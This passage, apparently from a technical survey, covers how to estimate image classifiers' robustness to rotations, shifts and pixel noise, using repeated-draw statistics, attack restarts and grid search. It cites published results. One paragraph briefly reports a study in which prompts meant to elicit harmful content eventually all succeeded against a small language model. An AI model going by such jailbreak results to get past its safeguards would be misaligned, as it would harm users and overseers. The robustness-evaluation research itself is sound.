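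The formula assumes independent draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that apply it to the test cases of a single program, which are not independent attempts. Treating the 200 steps of one gradient ascent as 200 draws would be a similar mistake in robustness testing, because each step starts where the last one ended. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that the formula may be slightly biased for its samples, which all come from one run of a search procedure.

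### What one more draw would find

The same record shows how fast the curve is still falling. The expected drop from $k$ to $k+1$ draws is

$$A_k - A_{k+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k-(1-p)^{k+1}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)^k\big].$$

The chance that an image has exactly one error in $k+1$ draws is $(k+1)\,p\,(1-p)^k$, since the error can be in any of $k+1$ positions. So

$$A_k - A_{k+1} = \frac{\text{expected share of images with exactly one error in } k+1 \text{ draws}}{k+1}.$$

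The last draw breaks a new image only if the model misclassifies that draw and classified all the earlier ones correctly. If the model misclassifies exactly one of an image's $k+1$ draws, that draw is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, so it comes last with probability $1/(k+1)$.

For model B in the earlier example, about 111 of the 1,000 images are expected to have exactly one error in 101 draws. Dividing by 101 gives 1.1 images, so the curve is still falling by about 0.11 percentage points per draw at that budget.

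Ecologists estimate the number of species that a survey has not yet met in a similar way. If the next animal they catch is of a new species, that species will have been seen exactly once, so the species seen once indicate how likely a new one is. This is the Good–Turing estimator. Good and Toulmin extended it to larger further samples, and *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes that their formula reduces to Good–Turing when the further sample is a single observation. Let $\Phi_j$ be the number of images with exactly $j$ errors in $K$ draws, leaving out images that the network always gets wrong. Applied here, the formula predicts that $m$ more draws will break

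$$\frac{m}{K}\Phi_1-\Big(\frac{m}{K}\Big)^2\Phi_2+\Big(\frac{m}{K}\Big)^3\Phi_3-\dots$$

additional images. For model B at 100 draws, the expected value of this sum for another 100 draws is 58.7 images, and the true expected number is 58.4. A single run would be much less exact, with a standard deviation of about 18 images, because every image with many errors adds plus or minus one depending on whether its count is odd or even.

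*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) explains that the Good–Toulmin formula can predict what further draws will find up to a doubling of the sample. It gives estimators that work up to a multiple proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and proves that no method can go further in general. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so 1,000 draws are a poor basis for predicting what a million would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) studies samples that can each reveal several species at once, much as one rotation angle applied to every test image can reveal several failures. It finds that the Good–Toulmin formula's error is within a factor of two of the best possible for predictions up to a doubling. Part of that error comes from dependence between species, which a tester can remove by drawing separate settings for each image.

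### What a plateau shows

A flat curve means that the attack has stopped finding new failures. If the network makes no error on an image in $K$ draws, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure share for that image is below about $3/K$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 draws. The one-degree, one-pixel failure region from the earlier example has a share of 1/2160, so 1,000 draws would miss it 63% of the time.

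A curve that has flattened can still fall later. Suppose a network is robust on 600 of 1,000 images, fails on half of all settings for another 200, and fails on one setting in a million for the last 200. Its expected score is 90% at one random draw per image, 80.0% at ten, and 79.8% at 10,000, but it falls to 67.4% at a million draws and 60.0% at ten million. A tester who stopped between ten and 10,000 draws could mistake the plateau for robust accuracy, which is about 20 points lower.

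A more gradual decline can look just as flat. Suppose that among the images with $p>0$, the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $Cp^{a-1}$ for some positive $a$. The remaining gap between $A_k$ and robust accuracy is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over these images. For large $k$ only small $p$ matters, where $(1-p)^k\approx e^{-kp}$, and substituting $u=kp$ gives

$$A_k-\mathrm{RA}\;\approx\;\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C p^{a-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,k^{-a}\int_0^\infty e^{-u}u^{a-1}\,du \;=\; C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a},$$

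where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The survival chance of each image falls exponentially, but the average falls only as a power of $k$, because some images with tiny failure shares remain at every budget.

If $a=0.1$, ten times as many draws reduce the gap by only 21%. A gap of 20 points at ten draws becomes 15.9 points at 100, 12.6 at 1,000 and 10.0 at 10,000. Between 900 and 1,000 draws the score drops by only about 0.13 points, which looks like convergence on a linear axis, but the score still overstates the network's robustness by 12.6 points. The *PRBench* figures for the network trained on random noise would fit an $a$ of about 0.01. In those figures, 2.2% of images had failure shares above 10%, 5.1% had failure shares above 1%, and nearly all the rest failed under AutoAttack. At that value of $a$, halving the gap would take about $2^{100}$ times as many draws.

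Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved this relationship for repeated attempts by language models. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the share of unsolved problems falls like $k^{-a}$, the density must behave like $p^{a-1}$ near zero. They checked the relationship on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts meant to make models produce harmful content. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was the exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no very resistant prompts slowed the average's decline, and the unsolved share fell faster than any power law.

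### Extrapolating beyond the last draw

The curve keeps falling, so it would be useful to estimate where it levels off. The unbiased formula can't be used for this because it is defined only for $k\le K$. Any such estimate requires an assumption about failure shares too small to show up in $K$ draws.

Under the power-law assumption, the remaining gap can be estimated from the numbers of images with exactly one and exactly two errors in $K$ draws. The share of images with exactly one error is about $a$ times the gap, and the ratio of images with two errors to images with one is about $(a+1)/2$. If 126 of 10,000 test images have exactly one error in 1,000 draws and 69 have exactly two, then $a = 2\times 69/126-1\approx 0.095$, and the gap is $1.26\%/0.095$, or about 13 points.

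But counts of this size vary by about 11 and 8, respectively, from run to run. With 115 and 77 images instead, $a$ would be 0.34 and the gap 3.4 points. With 137 and 61, $a$ would be negative, which is impossible for a density. The same network could easily produce any of these counts, so the estimate is close to useless even when the assumption holds.

The assumption can also fail. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with the usual method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve are correlated because they come from the same samples, and their variances are unequal. The curve may also be the sum of two power laws, in which case the one that dominates at few draws can hide the one that matters at many. For instance, if the gap after $k$ draws is $0.5/k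 + 0.02/k^{0.1}$, a line through the values at one and ten draws predicts a gap of 0.1 points at 1,000 draws, while the true gap is about 1 point.

Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the success rates of all problems, using the number of successes on each one. They found that its predictions were much closer than those of earlier methods to a reference based on 10,000 samples per problem. They also draw more samples for problems that the model has rarely solved. Similarly, a robustness tester could give extra draws to the images that have not yet failed.

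Kazdan and colleagues' distribution, however, assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so the model solves them all given enough attempts. For robustness, this would mean that the network fails somewhere on every image and that robust accuracy is zero. A tester could add a separate group of images with $p=0$ and estimate its size, but no finite number of draws can distinguish $p=0$ from $p=10^{-9}$, so the estimate would depend on the shape chosen for the distribution of the other failure shares.

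The finite test set also adds sampling error. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. Using the same images at two budgets gives a more precise estimate of the drop in accuracy between them, because only images that break between the two budgets affect it. If 40 of 1,000 images break, the drop is 4.0 points with a standard error of about 0.6. If none break, the true drop could still be up to about 0.3 points. These estimates do not account for errors that the attack cannot find.

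### Restarts of a gradient search

For a gradient search, the curve plots accuracy against the number of restarts. All the formulas above still hold if we replace draws with restarts and $p$ with $q$, the chance that one restart reaches a misclassified setting. This requires each restart to begin at an independent random point.

If the search checks every setting it visits, including the first, $q$ is at least as large as $p$, because a uniformly random starting point is itself an error with probability $p$. But a restart uses far more computation than a random draw. A run of $T$ steps takes about $2T$ passes, counting both forward and backward, and $2T$ random draws would find an error with probability $1-(1-p)^{2T}$. Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps on rotations and shifts, which takes about as much computation as 400 draws. If $p = 1/2160$, 400 draws find an error 17% of the time,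 so gradient ascent is better than random sampling only if it reaches the error from more than 17% of starting points. It may not do so on a loss surface with many low peaks.

Steps and restarts also compete for the same budget. Suppose a 100-step run finds an error with probability $q = 5\%$. With 1,000 steps in total, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds 40% of the time. If doubling the length raises $q$ to 8%, five runs of 200 steps succeed only 34% of the time, so the shorter runs are better. If it raises $q$ to 12%, the longer runs succeed 47% of the time. Roughly, longer runs are better only if $q$ grows faster than their length. But if an image has $q=0$ at 100 steps, no number of 100-step restarts will find an error, so a tester has to vary both.

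Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, advise tuning the attack with a single restart before adding as many restarts as the available compute allows. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) found that its own attack had nearly the same success rate with five restarts of 100 steps as with one run of 500. The paper attributes this to update directions that already vary enough without random starts, so the result depends on the attack.

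The horizontal axis should show passes through the network, because the number of restarts alone can be misleading. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), "10×5" means ten steps and five restarts for each of two step sizes, so the attack makes ten runs. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) takes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes per restart. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, can use a million queries per image on a well-known MNIST test, from 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each.

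### Restart experiments on pixel noise

Published experiments on pixel noise show how much restarts can change a score. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three defences that Kannan and colleagues had proposed earlier the same year in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). All three add a penalty to the training loss based on the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, clean logit pairing pulls the logits of different training images together, and adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and its perturbed version.

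They ran PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, on 1,000 random test images from each dataset. They began with common default settings, then changed the step size and the number of steps, and finally added restarts. The last column uses 10,000 restarts for MNIST and 100 for the other datasets:

| Dataset and training | Default PGD, one run | Tuned steps, one run | Tuned steps, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
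| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (released model) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

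Adding restarts alone reduced the logit-squeezing network's accuracy under attack on MNIST from 39.0% to 5.0%. With a single run of the attack, adversarial training with logit pairing was 1.1 points ahead of plain adversarial training, but with 10,000 restarts it was 2.3 points behind. The 10,000-restart attack used 200 steps per restart, or 2 million gradient steps for each image that survived.

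Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss that each of 10,000 restarts reached on single images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.30, the level that guarantees an error with ten classes. These images have a small $q$, which is why the curve kept falling for so long. The gradient-free attack SPSA with one restart could not replace the many restarts, since it left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy on MNIST.

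Robust accuracy may be lower than 5.0%. If it is zero and the score follows a power law, the drop from 39.0% to 5.0% corresponds to $a\approx 0.22$, and another 10,000-fold increase in restarts would lower the score to about 0.6%. If the curve has already levelled off, robust accuracy is about 5%. Two points on the curve are not enough to tell which case holds.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about its own logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network, reporting that accuracy "plateaus at 9 random restarts". This does not contradict Mosbach and colleagues, because the networks were different. However, an image on which 1% of restarts succeed survives nine restarts 91% of the time, so a plateau at nine is weak evidence about such images. The paper also checked that PGD reduces accuracy to zero when the perturbation is unlimited, which shows that the attack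 works but not that it finds the errors within the allowed range.

Accuracy under attack can level off as steps are added and still fall when restarts are added. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of attack steps to 100 without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach attacked the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He tested on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

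### A plateau that another attack breaks

Gowal and colleagues showed that restarts can stop helping while errors remain. Their first example is a toy classifier with three classes and a single input number. An attack that climbs the margin loss finds an error if it starts in the left half of the allowed range but not if it starts in the right half, so $q$ is 0.5 and two restarts succeed 75% of the time. In a variant where the wrong class overtakes the correct one only in a small part of the range, two restarts succeed 25% of the time.

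Their remedy, MultiTargeted, attacks each wrong class in turn, maximizing that class's score minus the correct class's score. In both toy cases it succeeds every time with two restarts. They proved that it always succeeds on any linear classifier with a convex perturbation set, given one restart for each wrong class. In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.2% of the errors that existed, and only 92.4% when just one wrong class was reachable.

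On four CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under ordinary PGD leveled off with more restarts, but MultiTargeted with one restart per class lowered it further than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. Ordinary PGD plateaued because the remaining images had a very small $q$ for its loss, although they had a larger $q$ for a different loss.

On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers had higher accuracy than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two had about the same accuracy under MultiTargeted, which uses a different loss.

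Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, changed the starting points instead. Random starts that differ in their pixels often produce nearly the same output, so many restarts cover the same part of the loss. Before starting the attack, they picked a random direction in the space of class scores and took two gradient steps to move the output in that direction. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average distance between the outputs at different starting points from 0.38 to 6.41.

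Both groups attacked the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory, with changes of up to 8/255, so their results can share a table:

| Attack | Tested by | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random starts, 20 steps × 20 restarts | Tashiro and colleagues | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, tuned, 20 steps × 10 restarts | Gowal and colleagues | 200 | 45.18% |
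| PGD, tuned, 1,000 steps × 180 restarts | Gowal and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| PGD, diversified starts, 20 steps × 20 restarts | Tashiro and colleagues | 400 | 44.45% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps × 20 restarts × 9 classes | Gowal and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| PGD, diversified starts, tuned, 150 steps × 20 restarts | Tashiro and colleagues | 3,000 | 44.00% |

Running tuned PGD for 900 times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Better starting points lowered it slightly more with only twice the original budget. A curve for tuned PGD alone would have looked nearly flat at 44.5%, even though other searches lowered accuracy by another half point.

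On a robust MNIST network, by contrast, ordinary PGD with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps lowered accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted with a comparable budget reached 88.43%. Diversified starts improved the attack by only 0.1 points at the smaller budget. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of this network's loss, which is far from linear near each image and has many local maxima, so adding restarts matters more than changing the loss. Rotations and shifts also produce many separate peaks in the loss, so restarts may matter a great deal for them too, but these experiments did not test that.

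### Recent practice

Many papers still treat a flat curve as evidence that the attack has found almost everything. *MemLoss* (2025) raised the steps and restarts of PGD against one of its CIFAR-10 networks, saw accuracy fall only nominally, and concluded that the attack was near its potential and that the network was not masking its gradients. The paper on stochastic smoothing drew the same conclusion about masking from flat results with up to 1,000 steps and several restarts. These conclusions do not follow from flat curves, because Gowal and colleagues got flat curves for networks on which another attack found more errors. *MemLoss* also ran AutoAttack, which gives better evidence because it includes other kinds of search.

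Other recent papers use restarts to check whether comparisons between models are stable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 20 image encoders by their results under ten-step PGD. The rankings with one restart and with five were nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.97. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two vision transformer designs using three random starts per image. With the extra starts, the attack succeeded more often on all four datasets, but the same design remained more vulnerable.

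These checks are reassuring only about small budgets. If 1% of restarts succeed on an image, five restarts will all fail 95% of the time, so if two models differ mainly in such images, the difference won't show up in either ranking. The reversal that Mosbach and colleagues found on MNIST appeared only when they compared one restart with 10,000.

To save compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack that left out one of its attacks, ran fewer steps and tested a quarter of the images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full version. It justifies the reduction by arguing that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps and that more steps rarely break the others, which leaves open whether more restarts would break them.

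*AttackBench* (2024) compares 20 gradient attacks under one fixed query budget and scores each by how close it comes to the best result any of them found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extend this to combinations of attacks and to several budgets. They count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query, and use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation causing an error, so that one run measures accuracy at every perturbation size. To build the combinations, they use a greedy procedure that repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per added query. They build the combinations on 17 robust networks and test them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network and budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

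As the budget grew, the procedure used most of the additional queries for restarts. For the usual limit on the change in each pixel value, restarts took 1,800 of the first 4,000 queries and 8,700 of the 12,000. No single run could use more than 1,000 queries, and the procedure gave some attacks only 100 or 200, because more steps rarely improved their perturbations. The combined attack came closer to the best known result with each increase in budget. On one of the ImageNet networks that Scionis and colleagues had held out, with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, its score rose from 96.7% of the best known result to 97.9% and then 98.4%, compared with 93.7% for AutoAttack. At 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of the 13 held-out networks, depending on how the experiment limited the perturbation.

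The best known result is the lowest accuracy that the whole pool of attacks reached when each ran at its full budget. A score of 98.4% therefore measures how far an attack with a smaller budget falls short of that result. Errors that every attack in the pool misses do not lower the score.

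## Grid search as a check on the training attack

For pixel noise, the best available reference is usually the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. For rotations and shifts, a grid search can be the reference instead. Engstrom and colleagues ran their 775-point grid against 19 networks and two attacks that use less compute against 13 of them, so for those 13 we can work out how much the two attacks missed.

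### Ten draws, 200 gradient steps and 775 grid points

The experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each trained in several ways. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which shift the image, so one variant omitted them. Another trained against pixel noise found by PGD. Two more applied one random rotation and shift to each image, drawn either from the attacker's allowed range or from a wider one (up to 40 degrees and about 13% of the width). The last two used worst-of-10 on the same two ranges.

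All figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column is the worst-of-10 score minus the grid score, in points.

| Network | Clean | One random draw | Gradient ascent | Worst-of-10 | Grid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 | 47.3 |
| MNIST, pixel noise | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| MNIST, random draws | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 2.5 |
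| MNIST, random draws, wider | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | – | – | 97.3 | – |
| MNIST, worst-of-10, wider | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – | 97.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10, no crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 15.0 | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel noise | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random draws | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 | 21.0 |
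| CIFAR-10, random draws, wider | 88.8 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 61.7 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | – | – | 69.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10, wider | 91.0 | 92.1 | – | – | 71.2 | – |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, no crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet, random draws | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 17.7 |
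| ImageNet, random draws, wider | 66.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 | 17.3 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | – | – | 52.8 | – |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10, wider | 74.6 | 71.4 | – | – | 50.2 | – |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the gap between accuracy against ten random draws and accuracy against the grid hardly matters, because neither 20% nor 3% would count as robust. It matters for the networks trained on random rotations. The CIFAR-10 one scores 79.9% against ten draws, which looks like a modest loss from a clean accuracy of 90%, but the grid breaks a further 21% of the images. Training on random draws shrank the gap from 47 points to 2.5 on MNIST, left it about the same on ImageNet, and slightly widened it on CIFAR-10. Whether a trained network has a small gap therefore depends on the dataset, and a small gap on MNIST is weak evidence of a small gap on photographs.

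Gradient ascent was weaker than ten random draws on all 13 networks. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of gradient ascent left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than a single random draw did. Gradient ascent could also rank networks in the wrong order. On MNIST, the network trained on pixel noise had higher accuracy under gradient ascent than the standard one (81.2% vs. 79.8%), but grid search reduced their accuracy to 1.2% and 26.0%, respectively.

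On ImageNet, the network trained on random draws scored 66.05% under gradient ascent and 65.96% on unchanged images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but a search that starts at a random angle may never try the unchanged image. Adding that image to every attack takes one forward pass and keeps measured robust accuracy from exceeding clean accuracy.

Training on random draws is worst-of-1 training, so the "one random draw" column tests the networks trained on the attacker's range with the same attack used in training. Their accuracy in that column is higher than under grid search by 3.6 points on MNIST, 32.0 on CIFAR-10 and 35.7 on ImageNet. For networks trained with worst-of-10, Engstrom and colleagues report accuracy only under a single draw and under grid search, so the gap between worst-of-10 and grid search cannot be computed.

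The worst-of-10 score of the CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10 on the attacker's range can be bounded, though. This network misclassifies 7.65% of single random draws, and grid search finds an error on 30.8% of its images. If the grid missed no vulnerable image, those images fail on about 25% of draws on average. Because $(1-p)^{10}$ is convex in an image's failure rate $p$, at least $0.75^{10}$, or nearly 6%, of them survive ten draws on average. The worst-of-10 score is therefore between 71% and the single-draw accuracy of 92%, so it overstates the grid score by 2 to 23 points. The same calculation for the network trained on random draws gives a range of 62% to 91%, and its measured score was 79.9%, so the lower end of such a range is not a good estimate.

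Accuracy on a single random draw is also a poor measure of progress. On CIFAR-10, switching from training on random draws to worst-of-10 training raised single-draw accuracy by 1.4 points and grid accuracy by 10.3 points.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran grids over shifts alone and rotations alone. The same worst-of-10 network had 83.0% accuracy under shifts and 81.8% under rotations. Both sets of failures include the 8.7% of images that the network gets wrong without any change, so together they cover at most 26.5% of the images. Under the joint grid, the network failed on 30.8%. At least 4% of the images therefore fail only when a rotation and a shift occur together, and a tester who checks rotations and shifts separately will count them as robust.

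One defence is applied at test time. The classifier makes several copies of its input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image width, and returns the most common label. On CIFAR-10 this raised the grid accuracy of the worst-of-10 network trained on the wider range from 71.2% to 81.5%. The grid is a less exact check here because the vote is random. The vote can go wrong by chance at any of the 775 grid points, so the grid search may find an error on an image that the classifier nearly always gets right.

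### Gradient ascent in training and testing

Yang and colleagues used the same ranges and 775-point grid on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They trained a 32-layer residual network, usually five times per method, and averaged the results. They were testing a penalty, added to the training loss, that grows as the network's output on a transformed image moves away from its output on the original. One version measures the difference between the logits, and another uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities.

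Under grid search, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 9.5% after standard training, 58.3% after training on one random draw per image, and 71.2% after worst-of-10 training. Adding a KL penalty to worst-of-10 training raised accuracy to 77.5%, and training with five steps of gradient ascent and a KL penalty gave 78.9%. Training on single random draws with a penalty gave 73.5%, which is higher than worst-of-10 training without a penalty. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 added 0.2 points in one pair of runs and 0.9 in another, but training took about three times as long.

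Networks designed to respond predictably to rotation also needed to be checked with grid search. One architecture built around quarter turns had 93.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 16.9% under grid search. Training it on random rotations raised its grid search accuracy to 71.6%.

Yang and colleagues also give only grid scores for their worst-of-10 networks, but they report a matched evaluation for networks trained with gradient ascent. In the table, "transformed only" means they updated the weights only on transformed images, and "mixed" means they used the originals too. Logit pairing is the logit version of the penalty.

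| Dataset | Training with gradient ascent | Tested with gradient ascent | Tested with the grid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | mixed | 95.3% | 84.8% | 10.5 |
| SVHN | transformed only | 95.5% | 87.3% | 8.2 |
| SVHN | mixed, logit pairing | 95.9% | 92.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed | 88.8% | 64.3% | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | transformed only | 89.9% | 69.7% | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed, logit pairing | 88.2% | 77.7% | 10.4 |
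| CIFAR-100 | mixed | 65.0% | 33.4% | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | transformed only | 65.6% | 37.9% | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | mixed, logit pairing | 66.0% | 52.6% | 13.5 |

On CIFAR-10, logit pairing looks like the worst of the three methods under the matched test but is the best by 8 points under the grid search. The standard errors of these averages are at most 0.4 points, so chance does not explain the reversal. On CIFAR-100, the matched test ranks the methods correctly but makes them look almost equal, with a spread of one point compared with 19 under the grid search.

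The penalty also cut the gap by more than half on all three datasets, compared with mixed training alone. A network that gives similar outputs across the range probably has fewer small failing regions for a weak attack to miss. Yang and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled several of their other networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The failing angles were more scattered after mixed training than after training on transformed images only, and logit pairing reduced the scatter.

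They selected the penalty strength by accuracy on the test images under the same grid they used for evaluation, which favours the penalised networks. Results on a finer grid suggest that this did little harm. With worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, mixed training with logit pairing beat training on only transformed images by 5.5 percentage points on a grid of 775 points and by 6.3 on a grid of 7,500.

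The later paper *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* uses worst-of-$k$ for both training and evaluation, and grid search only for evaluation. If it reports both evaluation scores for the same trained network, the matched gap for worst-of-$k$ can be measured directly.

### Black borders and mirrored borders

Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners of rotated pictures with black. Networks might fail on these pictures because rotation pushes part of the object out of the frame. To check, the team padded the pictures with black before rotating them, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these larger images.

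On this black canvas, the standard CIFAR-10 network scored 25.5% against worst-of-10 and 6.6% against the grid. The network trained on random draws scored 80.5% and 63.6%, a gap of 16.9 points instead of 21.0. The ImageNet network trained the same way scored 47.3% and 28.5%, a gap of 18.8 points. Cropping therefore doesn't explain the failures or most of the difference between the attacks.

Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which can be filled with black or with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations with black corners had a grid accuracy of 59.9% with black corners and 40.6% with mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored corners scored 41.5% with black corners and 54.0% with mirrored ones. Choosing between the two fills at random during training gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones. These figures come from an appendix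 that lists 8.1% for what seems to be the standard network that scores 2.8% in the main results, so they are safest to compare with one another.

The rule for the border is thus part of the perturbation set, and a grid that uses only the training fill can overstate robustness to rotations in general by almost 20 points. Part of the reason may be that the shape of the black corners gives away the angle. Yang and colleagues raised this concern about a network they trained to estimate the rotation and shift so that a second step could undo them. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.9% when they transformed the picture and then transformed it back, losing pixels at the border both times. It was 83.1% when they subtracted the estimate from the true parameters and transformed the original once by the difference. A deployed system could not do this subtraction, because it never sees the original image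 or the true parameters.

### What the grid steps over

A grid score is still an upper bound, because a failing region can fit between grid points, which are 1.5 pixels and 2 degrees apart. The region in the earlier example is one degree wide and one pixel wide in each direction of shift. If it lies at a random place inside the range, the grid misses it 82% of the time, while 775 random draws miss it 70% of the time.

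Random draws do better here because two thirds of the grid points have at least one parameter at the end of its range, where this region rarely reaches. The grid does better if a network fails mostly at extreme angles and shifts, because a random draw rarely lands exactly on an extreme. The training draws are therefore still useful alongside the grid.

A grid is certain to find any box-shaped failing region at least as long as the grid spacing in every direction, because the region must contain a grid point. The finer grid of Yang and colleagues had 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle, so its points were two thirds of a pixel and 0.8 degrees apart. It would always find the region in the example.

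On the worst-of-10 networks, accuracy was lower under the 7,500-point grid than under the 775-point grid, by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by less than one on SVHN. The ranking of the three methods tested did not change. These drops are small compared with the 10 to 32 percentage point differences between gradient ascent and the coarse grid on the two CIFAR datasets, so the coarse grid finds most of the errors that the finer one finds.

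But the two grids aren't nested. If both are evenly spaced and include the ends of each range, they share only 12 points, and the fine one doesn't include the unshifted image. Some images may fail on the coarse grid and pass on the fine one. Counting an image as robust only if it passes both would then give a lower accuracy than either grid alone, and so a larger drop than the one reported.

### Refining the spacing

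Halving the grid spacing gives a second grid that contains the first. The 5 shift values become 9 and the 31 angles become 61, for $9 \times 9 \times 61 = 4{,}941$ points, of which 4,166 are new. The tester needs to try the new points only on images that survived the first grid. Any image that now fails was wrongly counted as robust, so measured accuracy cannot rise. Halving again gives $17 \times 17 \times 121 = 34{,}969$ points.

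If the first halving of the grid spacing breaks 4% of the images and the second breaks 0.5%, most of the failing regions were wider than the spacing after the first halving. If each halving breaks as many images as the one before, the grid has not resolved the failures and its score is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. A run of small drops, like a flat curve for random draws, is evidence but not proof that the search has found nearly all the failures, because every grid so far will have missed regions much narrower than the last spacing.

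A grid with $m$ values for each of $d$ parameters has $m^d$ points, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by about $2^d$. Adding a scale factor and a shear with five values each increases a 775-point grid to 19,375 points. On 10,000 images, that requires about 194 million forward passes before any refinement. A grid is infeasible for spaces with many more parameters.

The tester can refine the search with less computation by looking near the points where an error seems most likely. For each surviving image, the tester records the margin loss at every grid point, then tries, for example, 50 random settings within one grid step of each of the five points with the highest loss. This takes 250 passes per image, a third as many as the original grid.

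Gradient ascent is more useful when started from high-loss grid points than as a separate attack, because it only has to refine perturbations that the grid search has already found. This local search will miss a narrow spike in the loss in a region where every grid point has a comfortable margin.

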